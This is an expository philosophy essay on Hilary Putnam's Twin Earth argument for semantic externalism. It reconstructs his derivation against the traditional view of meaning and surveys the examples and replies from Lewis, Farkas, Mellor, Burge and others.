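# Putnam's Twin Earth argument and the division between what experts know and what a community means

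## What Putnam was arguing against

Semantic externalism is the view that what a person's words mean depends partly on things outside that person. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) gave the view its best-known defence in two papers, *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He argued that the word "water" has a different meaning there than on Earth, even if a speaker on one planet is internally identical to a speaker on the other. He also pointed out that most people use words such as "gold" and "elm" without being able to tell gold or elms from their look-alikes, and rely on others in the community who can.

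Putnam was arguing against a view of meaning so familiar that philosophers seldom thought to defend it. On this view, a person who understands a word has a concept or rule in mind, and that concept or rule determines which things the word applies to.

### Extension and intension

The *extension* of a word is the set of things the word is true of. The extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. Putnam thought this the least troublesome notion in the subject, but he noted that it is idealized in two ways. Anything is either in a set or not, but many plants are neither clearly trees nor clearly something else. Also, a word strictly has an extension only in one of its senses, since "rabbit" can also mean a coward. Putnam set both complications aside, and his argument does not depend on them.

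Two terms can have the same extension and still differ in meaning. The stock example, which Putnam took over, is the pair "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and the reverse, both phrases are true of exactly the same animals. Yet they differ in meaning, since someone could fully understand both and still wonder whether some animal has a heart and no kidney. Philosophers therefore introduced a second notion, the *intension*, which is the concept or condition that goes with a term. On the traditional view, a thing must meet that condition to belong to the extension.

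So one extension can go with two intensions. Philosophers took it as obvious that one intension could not go with two extensions, and Putnam complained that none of them had ever argued for this. He traced their confidence to the ancient and medieval habit of treating a concept as a list of properties. Medieval theologians developed this model using the word "God", which they defined by joining "good", "powerful", "omniscient" and the other perfections. If a concept is such a list, a word applies to exactly the things that have all the listed properties, so two words with the same list must apply to the same things. The logical positivist Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) held that, ideally, the concept also supplied a way of recognizing whether a given thing falls under the word.

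The list model does fit some words, such as "bachelor", which means a man who has never married. But in *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) thought that philosophers had applied an account true of perhaps three hundred words to tens of thousands. It fails worst for natural-kind words, such as "lemon", "tiger" or "gold", which name sorts of things found in nature whose members we usually assume to share some hidden structure. A lemon that stays green all its life is still a lemon, even though yellow peel and tart taste seem to belong on the list for "lemon". Similarly, a three-legged tiger is still a tiger.

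Putnam tried to repair the definition by saying that a lemon belongs to a natural kind whose *normal* members are yellow and tart, but this fails too. Every lemon anyone has seen could be diseased, and healthy ones could be blue. Then no kind would have normal members that are yellow and tart, and by the repaired definition the fruit in our lemonade would not be lemons, which is absurd. He used the same cases against his former colleague Jerrold Katz, who represented the meaning of each word as a string of markers standing for concepts. Putting "yellow" into the entry for "lemon" would commit Katz to the claim that all lemons are yellow simply because of what the word means.

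These cases are a problem for definitions that list surface features. But a defender of the old picture could still hope that speakers have in their heads some subtler condition that no philosopher has yet written down, so Putnam needed an argument that would work against any inner condition.

### Why Frege moved meanings out of the mind

If an intension is a concept, and a concept is something in a person's mind, then meanings are mental. The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) rejected this conclusion. In a passage included in the teaching notes *Frege on sense and reference*, he argued that if every thought belonged to one person's consciousness, people could not share a science or contradict each other. They would be like two people arguing over whether a banknote is genuine when each means the one in his own pocket. Frege concluded that meanings are abstract, as numbers are, and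 that many people can grasp the same one. Carnap and his followers also treated meanings as abstract.

Putnam agreed that meanings are public. He objected that Frege and Carnap, having placed meanings outside the mind, still treated grasping them as something each person does alone. None of these philosophers, he wrote in the 1975 essay, doubted that understanding a word is being in a certain psychological state, rather as knowing how to factor numbers in one's head is. And if that state fixes which abstract meaning the person has grasped, it hardly matters whether we call the abstract object or the state the "meaning". Meanings would be public either way, as Frege wanted, because two people can be in the same psychological state, just as they can both be hungry. Frege's argument counts against identifying a meaning with one person's particular mental episode, but not against identifying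 it with a type of state that many people share.

### The two assumptions

Putnam boiled the tradition down to two assumptions:

(I) To know what a term means is simply to be in a certain psychological state.

(II) The meaning of a term, in the sense of its intension, determines its extension, so terms with the same intension have the same extension.

His claim is that no notion of meaning, and indeed no notion of any kind, satisfies both.

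The phrase "psychological state" in (I) covers memories and dispositions, since nobody thought that a person who knows the word "lemon" has lemons constantly in mind. But the phrase needs a further restriction. Psychologists can study people's knowledge of words, and if that is enough to make it a psychological state, then (I) is trivially true. Putnam found the restriction in an assumption he called *methodological solipsism*. Solipsism is the doctrine that nothing exists except oneself, but methodological solipsism is only a rule about which states count as properly psychological. A state counts if a person's being in it does not presuppose that any other individual exists. Putnam found the rule fairly explicit in Descartes and implicit in nearly all traditional philosophy of mind. In its strict form, it excluded even states that presuppose the thinker's own body.

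Jealousy shows how much the rule excludes. In the ordinary sense of the word, if Anna is jealous of Ben, then Ben must exist, and if she is jealous of Ben's regard for Clara, then Clara must exist too. This makes jealousy a psychological state in the *wide* sense, while states that meet the rule are psychological states in the *narrow* sense. To bring jealousy under the rule, a psychologist would have to redefine it so that Anna could be jealous of a person she had hallucinated. Putnam saw no point in such redefinitions unless narrow states influence one another regularly enough to yield psychological laws, and he took the record of three centuries of mentalistic psychology as strong evidence against the whole programme. That is a sweeping charge, but his argument about meaning requires only the distinction between narrow and wide states.

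Suppose, then, that the psychological states in (I) are narrow. Putnam showed that the two assumptions together imply that a speaker's narrow state fixes the extension of every word he uses. Imagine that Oscar, Putnam's standard speaker, is in the same total narrow state in two possible situations but attaches a different intension to "elm" in each. To understand a word, a speaker must have the right concept and also know that the word expresses it. An English speaker who has the concept of a wheel does not know what the German word "Rad" means until he learns that it expresses that concept. So in one situation Oscar knows that one intension is the meaning of "elm", and in the other he knows that a different one is. These are different psychological states, and by (I) both are narrow, which contradicts the assumption that his total narrow state was the same in both situations. His narrow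 state therefore fixes the intension, and by (II) the intension fixes the extension.

The reasoning about one person in two situations also applies to two people in the same situation, since different people can share a psychological state. If Oscar and Elmer understand a word differently, their psychological states must differ.

Putnam set out to refute this consequence. A single counterexample would be enough, in which two speakers are in the same narrow state but use the same word with different extensions. Anyone who accepts such a case has to give up (I) or (II). Putnam gave up (I) and kept (II) by counting the extension as part of the meaning. The American philosopher David Lewis, as Putnam read him, kept (I) and gave up (II). On Lewis's option, "water" has the same meaning for both speakers but different extensions in different surroundings, much as "I" means the same for everyone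 but refers to whoever says it.

Frege may not have held (I) in the narrow sense. Putnam wrote only that grasping an abstract meaning is "presumably" a narrow state. Tim Button, reviewing Putnam's *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity* (2016), replies that a follower of Frege should reject this and say that what somebody grasps depends partly on her community and environment. This is a good point about Frege, whose case for public thoughts does not require grasping to be narrow. It does less to defend the traditional picture, because a Fregean who accepts it has given up (I) as Putnam understood it and so sides with Putnam.

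### Duplicates, internalism and externalism

The simplest way to hold a person's narrow states fixed is to imagine a *duplicate*, a person exactly like another in every inner respect. Putnam's duplicates match molecule for molecule. For dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, he added that the duplicates also have the same verbalized thoughts, sense data and dispositions. If (I) and (II) are both true, the words of duplicates always have the same extension.

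*Internalism* is the view that a person's inner states alone determine what that person means or thinks, so two people in the same inner states must mean and think the same things. *Externalism* is the view that surroundings or community also help determine this, so two such people can differ. Externalism about the meanings of words is called semantic externalism, and externalism about the content of thoughts, meaning what someone believes or desires, is called content externalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* defines externalism modestly, as the view that what goes on inside the body does not *always*, *on its own*, fix what goes on in the mind. An externalist can therefore accept that the brain plays a very large part. Externalists also need not believe that thoughts are located outside the skull. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared thoughts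 to sunburn, which is on the skin even though a patch of red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. His comparison is a useful corrective to Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head".

It is hard to say what counts as "inner." Many writers include only the physical properties that a body has independently of anything outside it. Katalin Farkas objected that, on this definition, no one who denies that the mind is physical can be an internalist, even though Descartes, who denied it, is the standard example of one. Brie Gertler went further. She argued that no way of drawing the line correctly sorts the recognized views into internalist and externalist, and she advised philosophers to drop the debate in favour of better-defined questions. Putnam's extra clause for dualists meets Farkas's objection within his own argument, since his duplicates match in mind as well as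 in body, but it does not answer Gertler's doubt that any general line exists.

### Reference, meaning and thought

It is easy to confuse what a word refers to, what it means, and what the person using it is thinking. Ordinary speech encourages the confusion. Travellers back from Twin Earth might report that "water" there means XYZ, Putnam's label for the imaginary liquid, using "means" to give the word's extension. But Putnam noticed that nobody would say *the meaning* of the word there is XYZ, unless perhaps every adult on the planet knew the formula.

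Putnam and Lewis both allowed that "water" has different extensions on the two planets, but they disagreed about whether that makes its meaning different. Whether the duplicates' thoughts differ is a separate question. In his 1970s papers, Putnam described the duplicates as alike in their thoughts and drew his conclusion about their words. Colin McGinn in 1977 and Tyler Burge in 1979 applied the conclusion to beliefs and desires, and Putnam later agreed.

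### How the argument reached print

Putnam had once held the view he attacked. In the early 1960s he, Katz and Jerry Fodor, who were all teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed that "semantic rules" known implicitly to every competent speaker give each word its meaning. In a prize lecture, *The Development of Externalist Semantics* (2013), he recalled how he stopped believing this. When he returned to the subject for a course at Harvard in 1967, he asked himself what the rules for "gold" could be. John Locke's account of our idea of gold had included the power to dissolve in aqua regia, a mixture of strong acids. Putnam had no idea what aqua regia was, so that could hardly be part of what he meant by the word. The other candidate rules failed too, until all that remained was that gold is a metal, which is too little to single it out. He concluded that nothing in an ordinary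 speaker's head is enough to settle what the speaker's word "gold" refers to.

He presented the new view in lectures at Seattle in the summer of 1968 and at the University of Minnesota, in 1968 according to the 1975 essay or 1969 according to the later lecture. The first version in print was *Is Semantics Possible?*, which he had also delivered in 1968. It contains a forerunner of Twin Earth, in which colonists arrive on a far planet having forgotten every test that tells aluminum from molybdenum. They guess which metal on board is which, and get it wrong. Putnam held that from then on their word "aluminum" means molybdenum, although they associate with it everything that an ordinary speaker on Earth does. More than fifty years later, Joseph Almog and Andrea Bianchi called the paper a breakthrough and thought it undervalued compared with the more famous work that followed.

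Saul Kripke had meanwhile reached similar conclusions from another direction. In the preface to *Naming and Necessity* (1980), he dated most of his views to about 1963–64. He began with proper names, denying that a description gives a name its meaning or even fixes whom it refers to. From there, he wrote, it was "a short step" to words for natural kinds. Putnam learned of this work only in 1970, when news of Kripke's lectures at Princeton spread. Kripke held that natural-kind words are rigid, meaning that they pick out the same kind in every possible situation we describe, and Putnam treated this as another way of making his own point.

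Putnam thought of Twin Earth in December 1972, while writing the first draft of *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. By then he had been an externalist for some five years, because of examples like gold and the way scientists treat samples. He published the short version, *Meaning and Reference*, for a symposium of the American Philosophical Association on 28 December 1973, and the full essay appeared in 1975. Button, who does not share the usual verdict about "water" on Twin Earth, concludes that the story is more an illustration of externalism than an argument for it.

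## The Twin Earth argument step by step

Putnam offered three counterexamples to the traditional picture, about water, about two metals and about two trees.

### Water in 1750

Twin Earth is a planet somewhere in the galaxy that resembles ours in nearly every detail, and its people speak English. But the liquid they call "water" is not H₂O. Its chemical formula is long and complicated, so Putnam abbreviates it to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, fills the oceans and lakes, and falls as rain.

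Suppose a spaceship from Earth lands on Twin Earth. At first the crew will assume that "water" means the same on both planets. Once they find out what the liquid is made of, they will report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. A crew from Twin Earth visiting us would start with the same assumption and end up reporting that on Earth the word means H₂O. Putnam saw no puzzle about extension here. Our word "water" is true of whatever consists of H₂O molecules and theirs of whatever consists of XYZ molecules, so the liquid in each planet's lakes is not water in the other planet's sense.

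A traditional philosopher can accept all of this, because space travellers know chemistry. If an Earth speaker thinks of water as H₂O and her counterpart thinks of it as XYZ, they have different concepts, and the difference in extension may follow from that. Katalin Farkas (2003), in *What Is Externalism?*, observed that an internalist could also grant a difference in meaning if XYZ were blue and bitter. The story counts against the tradition only if the difference between the liquids does not affect the speakers' psychological states.

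Putnam therefore moved the scenario back to about 1750, when neither planet had developed chemistry. Oscar is a typical English speaker on Earth, and Twin Oscar is his counterpart. Whatever Oscar believes about water, Twin Oscar believes about the liquid he calls "water". They can be exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Yet Putnam held that Oscar's word was true of H₂O in 1750 as much as in 1950, and that Twin Oscar's was true of XYZ. He concluded that the two men understood the word differently, though their scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover this.

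Oscar cannot state the difference between water and XYZ, so something else must determine which of them his word "water" refers to. Putnam's explanation is that Oscar uses the word for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff he and his neighbours call "water", and finding out whether two samples are the same liquid can take any amount of research. If someone had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would have been wrong to call it water, as he would have done.

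### The derivation

The story turns the tradition's two assumptions, (I) about knowing a meaning and (II) about what a meaning determines, into a contradiction:

1. In 1750, Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. If (I) is true, speakers in the same narrow state attach the same intension to "water".
3. So Oscar and Twin Oscar attach the same intension to "water".
4. If (II) is true, the same intension brings with it the same extension.
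5. So "water" has the same extension for Oscar and Twin Oscar.
6. But Oscar's word is true of H₂O and not of XYZ, while Twin Oscar's is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so (I) or (II) is false. The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny one of the two premises taken from the story, either that the two men are in the same state or that their words have different extensions.

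Dale Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, complained that Putnam merely presupposed that a word's extension is part of its meaning, and called this the argument's Achilles' heel. But the six lines do not contain that presupposition, since they mention only what the word is true of, and the contradiction arises whether or not we count this as part of meaning. The presupposition matters afterwards, when we decide which assumption to drop.

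### Two metals and two trees

In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. For his next case, Putnam supposed that experts, but only experts, can tell a molybdenum pan from an aluminum one. On Twin Earth, molybdenum is as common as aluminum is here, manufacturers make pots and pans out of it, and the two names are switched, so what people there call "aluminum" is molybdenum. Visitors from Earth would probably suspect nothing, especially if the natives told them that the pans were aluminum. Yet a metallurgist from either planet could easily tell which metal it was.

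If Oscar and Twin Oscar know no metallurgy, their psychological states may be the same when they say "aluminum", but Oscar's word is true of one metal and Twin Oscar's of the other. So the argument works even today, among people who have experts they can consult, and does not depend on a time when everyone was ignorant. It led Putnam to his thesis that speakers divide the linguistic labor.

The metals example has a further advantage, which is that both metals exist. *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* (Farkas, 2003) reports that Jerry Fodor once tried to avoid the conclusion of the water example by claiming that the laws of nature rule out XYZ. That reply does not work for molybdenum. The example's weakness is that molybdenum is nearly four times as dense as aluminum, so a cook would notice the difference on picking up the pan. Putnam admitted that he did not know whether pans could be made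 of molybdenum, or whether they would look like aluminum ones. He pointed out that he had acquired the word all the same, which is a small piece of evidence for his view of what speakers need to know.

Putnam's example of elms and beeches does not require another planet. He admitted that he could not tell the two trees apart and that his concepts of them were exactly the same. All he could have said of either was that it is a common deciduous tree. If his concept fixed the extension, "elm" and "beech" would be true of the same trees when he used them. But if Putnam had pointed at a beech and said "That's an elm", he would have said something false. We take his word "elm" to be true of elms, just as a forester's is.

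Someone might object that Putnam's psychological state does differ between "elm" and "beech", because he associates one kind of tree with the first word and another kind with the second. Putnam replied by imagining a Twin Earth where the two words are switched. His duplicate there associates the words with the same vague idea of a common deciduous tree as Putnam does, but when he says "elm" he is talking about beeches. Any difference between "elm" and "beech" in Putnam's mind also exists in his duplicate's mind, so it cannot explain why Putnam's "elm" applies to elms.

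### Which assumption to give up

Both ways out of the contradiction give up the idea that a speaker's inner state determines what his words are true of. Putnam dropped (I), so the twins' words differ in meaning even though the twins are in the same inner state. David Lewis, as Putnam read him, dropped (II), so the twins' words have the same meaning but different extensions.

Dropping (II) is natural for a word like "I". When Oscar and Twin Oscar both think "I have a headache", each refers to himself, but nobody concludes that the word has two meanings or that the men have different concepts of themselves. Putnam thought that "water" resembles "I" in this respect, because it is tied to the liquid around the speaker, and he admitted that this left both options open. Lewis treated the meaning of a word as a function that takes facts about the situation and returns an extension. Carnap's functions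 took only a possible world as input, and Lewis added the speaker and the setting. "Water" then has the same function on both planets, which returns H₂O here and XYZ there. Two-dimensional semantics later developed a related idea.

Putnam gives his reason for choosing differently in a footnote to *Meaning and Reference*. If "water" had the same meaning on both planets, and its pronunciation on Twin Earth drifted to "quaxel", then "water" and "quaxel" would have the same meaning despite referring to different liquids, because a change of sound is not a change of meaning. Putnam found this highly counterintuitive. If we accept it, he asked, why not also say that "elm" as he uses it means the same as "beech" as you use it? In the longer essay he added that if the words "elm" and "beech" were switched on Twin Earth, we would say that "elm" means beech there, not that it has the same meaning as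 on Earth.

The "quaxel" argument is weaker than it looks, because the same renaming can be tried on "I". If the people of Twin Earth came to say "quaxo" for "I", we would still say that the two words mean the same, although Oscar and Twin Oscar each use their word to refer to themselves. The argument therefore persuades only someone who already thinks that "water" differs from "I". Putnam thought it did, since "I" changes its reference with each new speaker, while Oscar's "water" is true of H₂O however far away it is, and never of XYZ. His best support comes from the elm and beech example, since saying that "elm" and "beech" have the same meaning would give up much of what we ordinarily want from the word "meaning".

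Putnam acknowledged that his own choice has drawbacks too. Counting extension as part of meaning makes it trivially true that meaning determines extension, which is not quite (II) as the tradition understood it. If "intension" still stands for the speaker's concept, the twins share an intension but differ in extension, so (II) in that sense is false. *Water and Water on Twin Earth and the Metaphysics of Words* (2025) describes the twins this way. Putnam also had to accept that a person can know two synonyms without knowing that they are synonyms. If Oscar speaks German as well as English, "beech" and "Buche" apply to the same trees and go with the same vague idea, so by Putnam's account they are exact synonyms. Yet Oscar may read "beech" on a sign and not know whether the tree is a *Buche*. Putnam expected any repair of our notion of meaning to have some odd consequences, and he allowed that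 formal theories like Lewis's could be valuable. His case for dropping (I) therefore depends on which oddities are easier to accept.

### Can Oscar and Twin Oscar be exact duplicates?

The human body is about 60 percent water, so if Twin Earth has no H₂O, Twin Oscar has XYZ in his blood and brain and cannot match Oscar molecule for molecule. Most discussions set this problem aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* does so in a parenthesis, and *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* asks readers to ignore the "inessential fact". The problem deserves a better answer, because an internalist who thinks mental states are brain states could say that the twins have different brains and therefore different mental states, which would make the first line of the derivation false.

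Putnam was more careful than many who retell his argument. He wrote that readers may imagine an identical copy of themselves on Twin Earth, but that his stories do not depend on it. When he described Oscar and Twin Oscar in 1750, he made them alike in appearance, feelings and thoughts, and did not mention molecules. He introduced a copy that matches "molecule for molecule" only in his elm and beech example. Nothing prevents a perfect match there, since nobody's body contains elms or beeches and both trees can grow on both planets.

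If Oscar once stood in front of an elm while his aunt said "elm", his duplicate on Twin Earth would have stood in front of a beech, and the two would have slightly different images in their eyes and perhaps in their memories. To make the match exact, we should therefore choose a speaker who learned both words from conversation and has never had either tree pointed out to him, as is true of many city dwellers. With that speaker, the objection from body chemistry no longer applies, and the derivation works with "elm" in place of "water".

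Farkas drew a bolder conclusion from how readily people ignore the problem. She thinks the twins never needed to match physically. In her example, the difference is inside the body. What people on Twin Earth call "meningitis" has the same symptoms as our meningitis, but a different bacterium causes it. In 1750 Oscar has one disease and Twin Oscar the other, and nobody on either planet has identified the bacterium responsible. Oscar's word seems to refer to one disease and Twin Oscar's to the other, for the same reasons as in the water story. She also cited a version Putnam gave in 1981, in which Twin Earth's "water" is 20 percent grain alcohol and the people's body chemistry makes them react to it as we react to water. The bodies plainly differ, but few readers have thought that this spoils the case. In her view, the twins have to be alike in how things seem to them. If they swapped places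 without knowing it, and their body chemistry changed to suit, neither would notice anything.

Her proposal suits Descartes and others who think of the inner as what is present to consciousness. It will not satisfy internalists who identify mental states with brain states, because they can say that subtle physical differences matter even when nobody feels them. An argument against them needs the physical match, which the tree example provides and the meningitis case does not.

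### Did "water" cover XYZ in 1750?

Other critics have denied that the twins' words differ in extension. Eddy Zemach (1976) and D. H. Mellor (1977) objected that in 1750 "water" may have applied to any clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, and so to both H₂O and XYZ on both planets. Oscar and Twin Oscar would then have been in the same psychological state and used the word with the same extension, so no contradiction would follow. A chemist who later refused to call XYZ "water" would have narrowed the word rather than corrected a mistake. In *Natural kinds*, Mellor concluded that the Twin Earth stories do not refute Fregean accounts of such words, and that Putnam's account of extension is false of nearly all natural kinds.

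Jacquette's paper reaches the same objection by considering what speakers have in mind. Oscar intends to talk about the liquid as he experiences it, and it does not follow that he intends to talk about H₂O, even if the two are identical. This is true, but Putnam never claimed that Oscar had H₂O in mind. If Oscar's word is true of a certain liquid, and that liquid is H₂O, then his word is true of H₂O whether or not he knows it. Jacquette's objection works only if Oscar's word is true of everything he would find indistinguishable from water, which is what Zemach and Mellor maintain.

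Farkas turned the objection into a dilemma about whether the speakers of 1750 regarded the hidden structure of water as relevant to being water. If they did not, the fact that the local liquid happened to be H₂O cannot restrict their word to H₂O. Otherwise, a person who had seen only ring-necked ducks would have a word "duck" that was false of tufted ducks, even if she neither noticed nor cared about the difference. Suppose instead that they did regard it as relevant. Farkas doubts that people with no idea of what such a structure might be could have intended anything definite by "the same structure as this". To give Putnam his best case, she imagines speakers who know that liquids have molecular structures but have not yet worked out water's. They use "water" for whatever shares the molecular structure of *this* liquid. But in that case, she says, "water" works like "I", which an internalist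 can explain.

The first half of the dilemma is a serious problem for Putnam's choice of date, since very few people in 1750 had a notion of molecular structure. The second half is less serious, because Farkas concedes that for such speakers "water" has different extensions on the two planets, which is all that line 6 of the derivation requires. She disagrees about what to conclude from the contradiction, and her position there is close to Lewis's.

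The word "water" may also have been vague in 1750, so that there was no fact about whether XYZ was water. Joseph LaPorte has argued along these lines with a story about Deuterium Earth, whose ocean consists of heavy water, a compound of oxygen and a heavier form of hydrogen. In his view, we refined a vague word to include heavy water, rather than *discovering* that heavy water is a kind of water. In *Dwatery ocean*, Massimi (2012) disputes his account of chemical words. If LaPorte is right, Oscar and Twin Oscar shared a word that was vague in the same way, and chemists later made it precise in different ways on the two planets.

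### Archimedes and the piece of metal

Putnam's answer uses the example of gold. He held that "gold" has had practically the same extension for two thousand years, and that when Archimedes used the Greek word *chrysos*, it was true of the same metal as our word. He imagines a piece of metal that is not gold but that nobody in Archimedes' day could have told from gold. Archimedes would have called it *chrysos*, and Putnam says he would have been wrong. His opponent says Archimedes would have been right, because the word then meant whatever passed the tests of the time. If someone asks who can say that Archimedes was wrong, Putnam replies that we can, using the best theory we now have.

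Putnam asked how Archimedes himself would react, to show that this claim does not merely impose our own way of talking. If X is not gold, it behaves differently from gold in some situations. It might separate into two metals when melted, or vaporize at a different temperature. If Archimedes watched these experiments, he could see that X does not behave like the rest of what he calls *chrysos*, even without understanding why. He would begin to suspect that X was not gold. If we then explained the difference in structure, Putnam had no doubt that Archimedes would agree with us. Archimedes' readiness to take back what he had said shows that he was not using the word simply for whatever passed his tests.

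The same test applies to Oscar. Putnam made XYZ indistinguishable from water only at normal temperatures and pressures, so someone could presumably show Oscar a difference. It is less obvious how he would respond. He might agree that XYZ was never water, or he might say that there are two kinds of water. Chemists count heavy water as water even though it freezes at almost four degrees Celsius. Putnam acknowledged that a difference in behaviour does not prove that X is not gold, but only makes that hypothesis worth taking seriously.

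The reply also relies on *realism* about science, the view that scientific theories describe, more or less accurately, a world that exists independently of them. For a realist, Archimedes' theory and ours are two attempts to describe the same metal, and ours is the better one. An anti-realist will find it as arbitrary to judge Archimedes by our theory as to judge him by a Neanderthal's. Putnam answers that the anti-realist should not talk about extensions at all, because extension depends on truth and a strict anti-realist has no notion of truth that reaches beyond a single theory. She can say, with John Dewey, that Archimedes was warranted in calling X gold and that we would not be, but she cannot keep the notion of extension and tie it to the tests of each period. Putnam did not try to prove realism in the essay, but he remarked that only realism explains how scientists with different theories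 can communicate their results.

This is a good reply to an opponent who rejects realism, but Zemach and Mellor need not reject it. One can believe that H₂O and XYZ are real, different substances and that Oscar's word was true of both, just as "liquid" is true of both. Realism allows there to be a fact about what Oscar's word covered that Oscar did not know, but we cannot infer from realism what that fact was. To establish it, Putnam relied on a claim about how speakers intend to use such words. He thought this claim was beyond serious doubt for present-day English but admitted that we cannot be certain of it for ancient Greek.

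In *Externalism without Essentialism*, Jacob McDowell argues that Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth also depends on Kripke's *essentialism*, the doctrine that a substance such as water has a nature it could not have lacked. Putnam later distanced himself from this doctrine, and McDowell also rejects it because he thinks it does not fit the way scientists classify things. But without it, McDowell argues, Putnam has no single, general notion of what makes two samples the same substance, and no guarantee that "gold" has kept its reference from Archimedes' theory to ours. If McDowell is right, the Twin Earth argument depends on contested claims about the nature of substances as well as on claims about meaning.

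The elm case needs none of this. Foresters could tell elms from beeches in 1750 and still can, and nobody is tempted to say that Putnam's word "elm" covered beeches because he could not see the difference. So an internalist who rejects Putnam's verdict about water still has to explain how the city dweller and his duplicate, identical molecule for molecule, can be talking about different trees.

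## How samples and surroundings fix what a word refers to

Oscar had no experts on water to rely on in 1750. In Putnam's view, the liquid around him determined what his word "water" referred to. People explain words like "water" using samples, and a sample may have a nature its users don't fully know.

### Defining a word by pointing

Suppose a woman points to a glass and tells a child, "This liquid is water." Philosophers call a definition by pointing an *ostensive definition*. Putnam held that she assumes the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what she and others in her community have called "water" on other occasions. If she is right, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. If the glass contains gin, she does not want the child to accept the definition, and one of a series of what Putnam called "fallback" conditions applies instead.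 Presumably the child should then ignore the glass and go by other samples.

The water in a glass is also a drink, a liquid and a compound of hydrogen, so pointing at it does not show which of these the speaker is naming. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, after the Latin for "as". Ian Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, thinks Putnam had an answer from the start. The speaker says or implies that she is naming a *liquid*, and the word then covers whatever is the same liquid as her sample. This answer depends on what counts as the "same liquid".

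A speaker can also explain the word "water" by describing water or by giving a test for it. Putnam treated both as other ways of pointing out a standard. For a test, the standard is the normal local stuff that passes it, and a thing is water only if it is the same liquid as that stuff. So XYZ is not water, though it passes every test available in 1750. An unusual liquid on Earth that passes the tests but differs in structure from the other stuff that passes them is not water either.

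Putnam called being the same liquid a *theoretical* relation because only research can settle whether it holds between two samples. Later research could overturn even the most certain example. He used this to explain why the meaning of "water" did not change when chemistry arrived. Speakers in 1750 and 1850 could both have pointed to Lake Michigan as an example of water. The first might have thought that XYZ was the same liquid as the stuff in the lake, while the second would have known it was not. On Putnam's account, they had different beliefs about the liquid but the same standard for the word.

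### Putnam's two formulas

Putnam made the role of the sample precise by imagining that he points to the same glass in two possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. In W₁, the actual world, the glass contains H₂O. In W₂ it contains XYZ, which people there call "water". Let g(W) be the liquid in the glass in world W, and let S(x, y) mean that x is the same liquid as y. (Putnam wrote this relation as "same" with a subscript L.) There are then two ways to understand "This is water".

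(1′) In every world, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass *in that world*:

∀W ∀x in W: x is water ↔ S(x, g(W))

(2′) In every world, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass *in the actual world*:

∀W ∀x in W: x is water ↔ S(x, g(W₁))

Under (1′), the sample comes from whichever world we are considering, so XYZ is water in W₂, and the word "water" has the same meaning in both worlds but refers to a different liquid in each. Under (2′), the sample always comes from the actual world, so the XYZ in W₂ is not water, though people there call it "water", and their word has a different meaning from ours.

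The sentence "If the lakes had been full of XYZ, there would have been no water in them" is true under (2′) and false under (1′), so a reader who finds it true is using "water" as Putnam thought we all do. He held that anyone who explains "water" by pointing intends (2′), because "this" refers to the liquid actually in the glass, even when we are talking about what might have been.

Formula (2′) requires us to compare a liquid in one world with a liquid in another. Putnam thought this was no stranger than comparing heights across worlds. If a man is five feet tall in W₁ and a woman is five feet tall in W₂, they have the same height. Likewise, a liquid in W₂ is the same as ours if it has the important physical properties in W₂ that ours has here.

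If (2′) is correct, "water" is rigid in Kripke's sense, because it picks out the same kind of liquid in every world that contains any. The set of things the word is true of can still vary from world to world. McDowell notes that there could have been more gold than there is. The word "gold" would then have been true of more things, but it would still have named the same metal.

### A necessary truth found by experiment

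Formula (2′) leads to a surprising conclusion about "water is H₂O":

1. In any world, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as our actual sample.
2. Our actual sample is H₂O.
3. Nothing in any world is the same liquid as a sample of H₂O unless it is H₂O too.
4. So in every world, all water is H₂O.

A statement that is true in every possible world is *necessary*. "Water is H₂O" is necessary, but it is also *a posteriori*, meaning that we can know it only through experience, because chemists had to discover line 2 by experiment. Since Kant, philosophers had argued over whether all necessary truths are true by meaning alone. According to Putnam, both sides assumed that anyone could in principle know a necessary truth without investigating the world. He credited Kripke as the first to see that this assumption is false.

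Putnam accepted that we can imagine having experiences that would make it rational to believe water is not H₂O, such as learning that chemists had made a mistake in all their earlier analyses. But it does not follow that water is something else in some possible world. When we try to describe such a world, we describe one where the lakes contain XYZ instead of water and people drink XYZ.

The argument depends on line 3, which is a claim about liquids and does not follow from how we use the word. Someone could accept (2′) and still think that the liquid in our glass might have had a different composition. Nathan Salmon objected more generally that Kripke and Putnam were wrong to think that a theory of reference by itself has substantial consequences about essences. He is right about this argument, since without line 3 we can conclude only that water in any world is the same liquid as ours.

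### Is "water" like "here"?

Words such as "I", "now" and "here" are *indexical*, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them, when and where. Putnam claimed that "water" also has an indexical part, which had gone unnoticed, because water is whatever is the same liquid as the water *around here*. He treated this feature as the same thing as rigidity.

Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, rejected Putnam's claim that "water" has an indexical component. In his example, English speakers travel to Twin Earth and, still speaking English, say of a stream of XYZ, "Water flows in that stream." If "water" meant "the same liquid as the stuff we call 'water' around here", their statement would be true, because on Twin Earth "here" refers to Twin Earth. But Putnam held that there is no water on Twin Earth, so the visitors are mistaken. "Water" therefore keeps its reference when its speakers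 travel, unlike "here".

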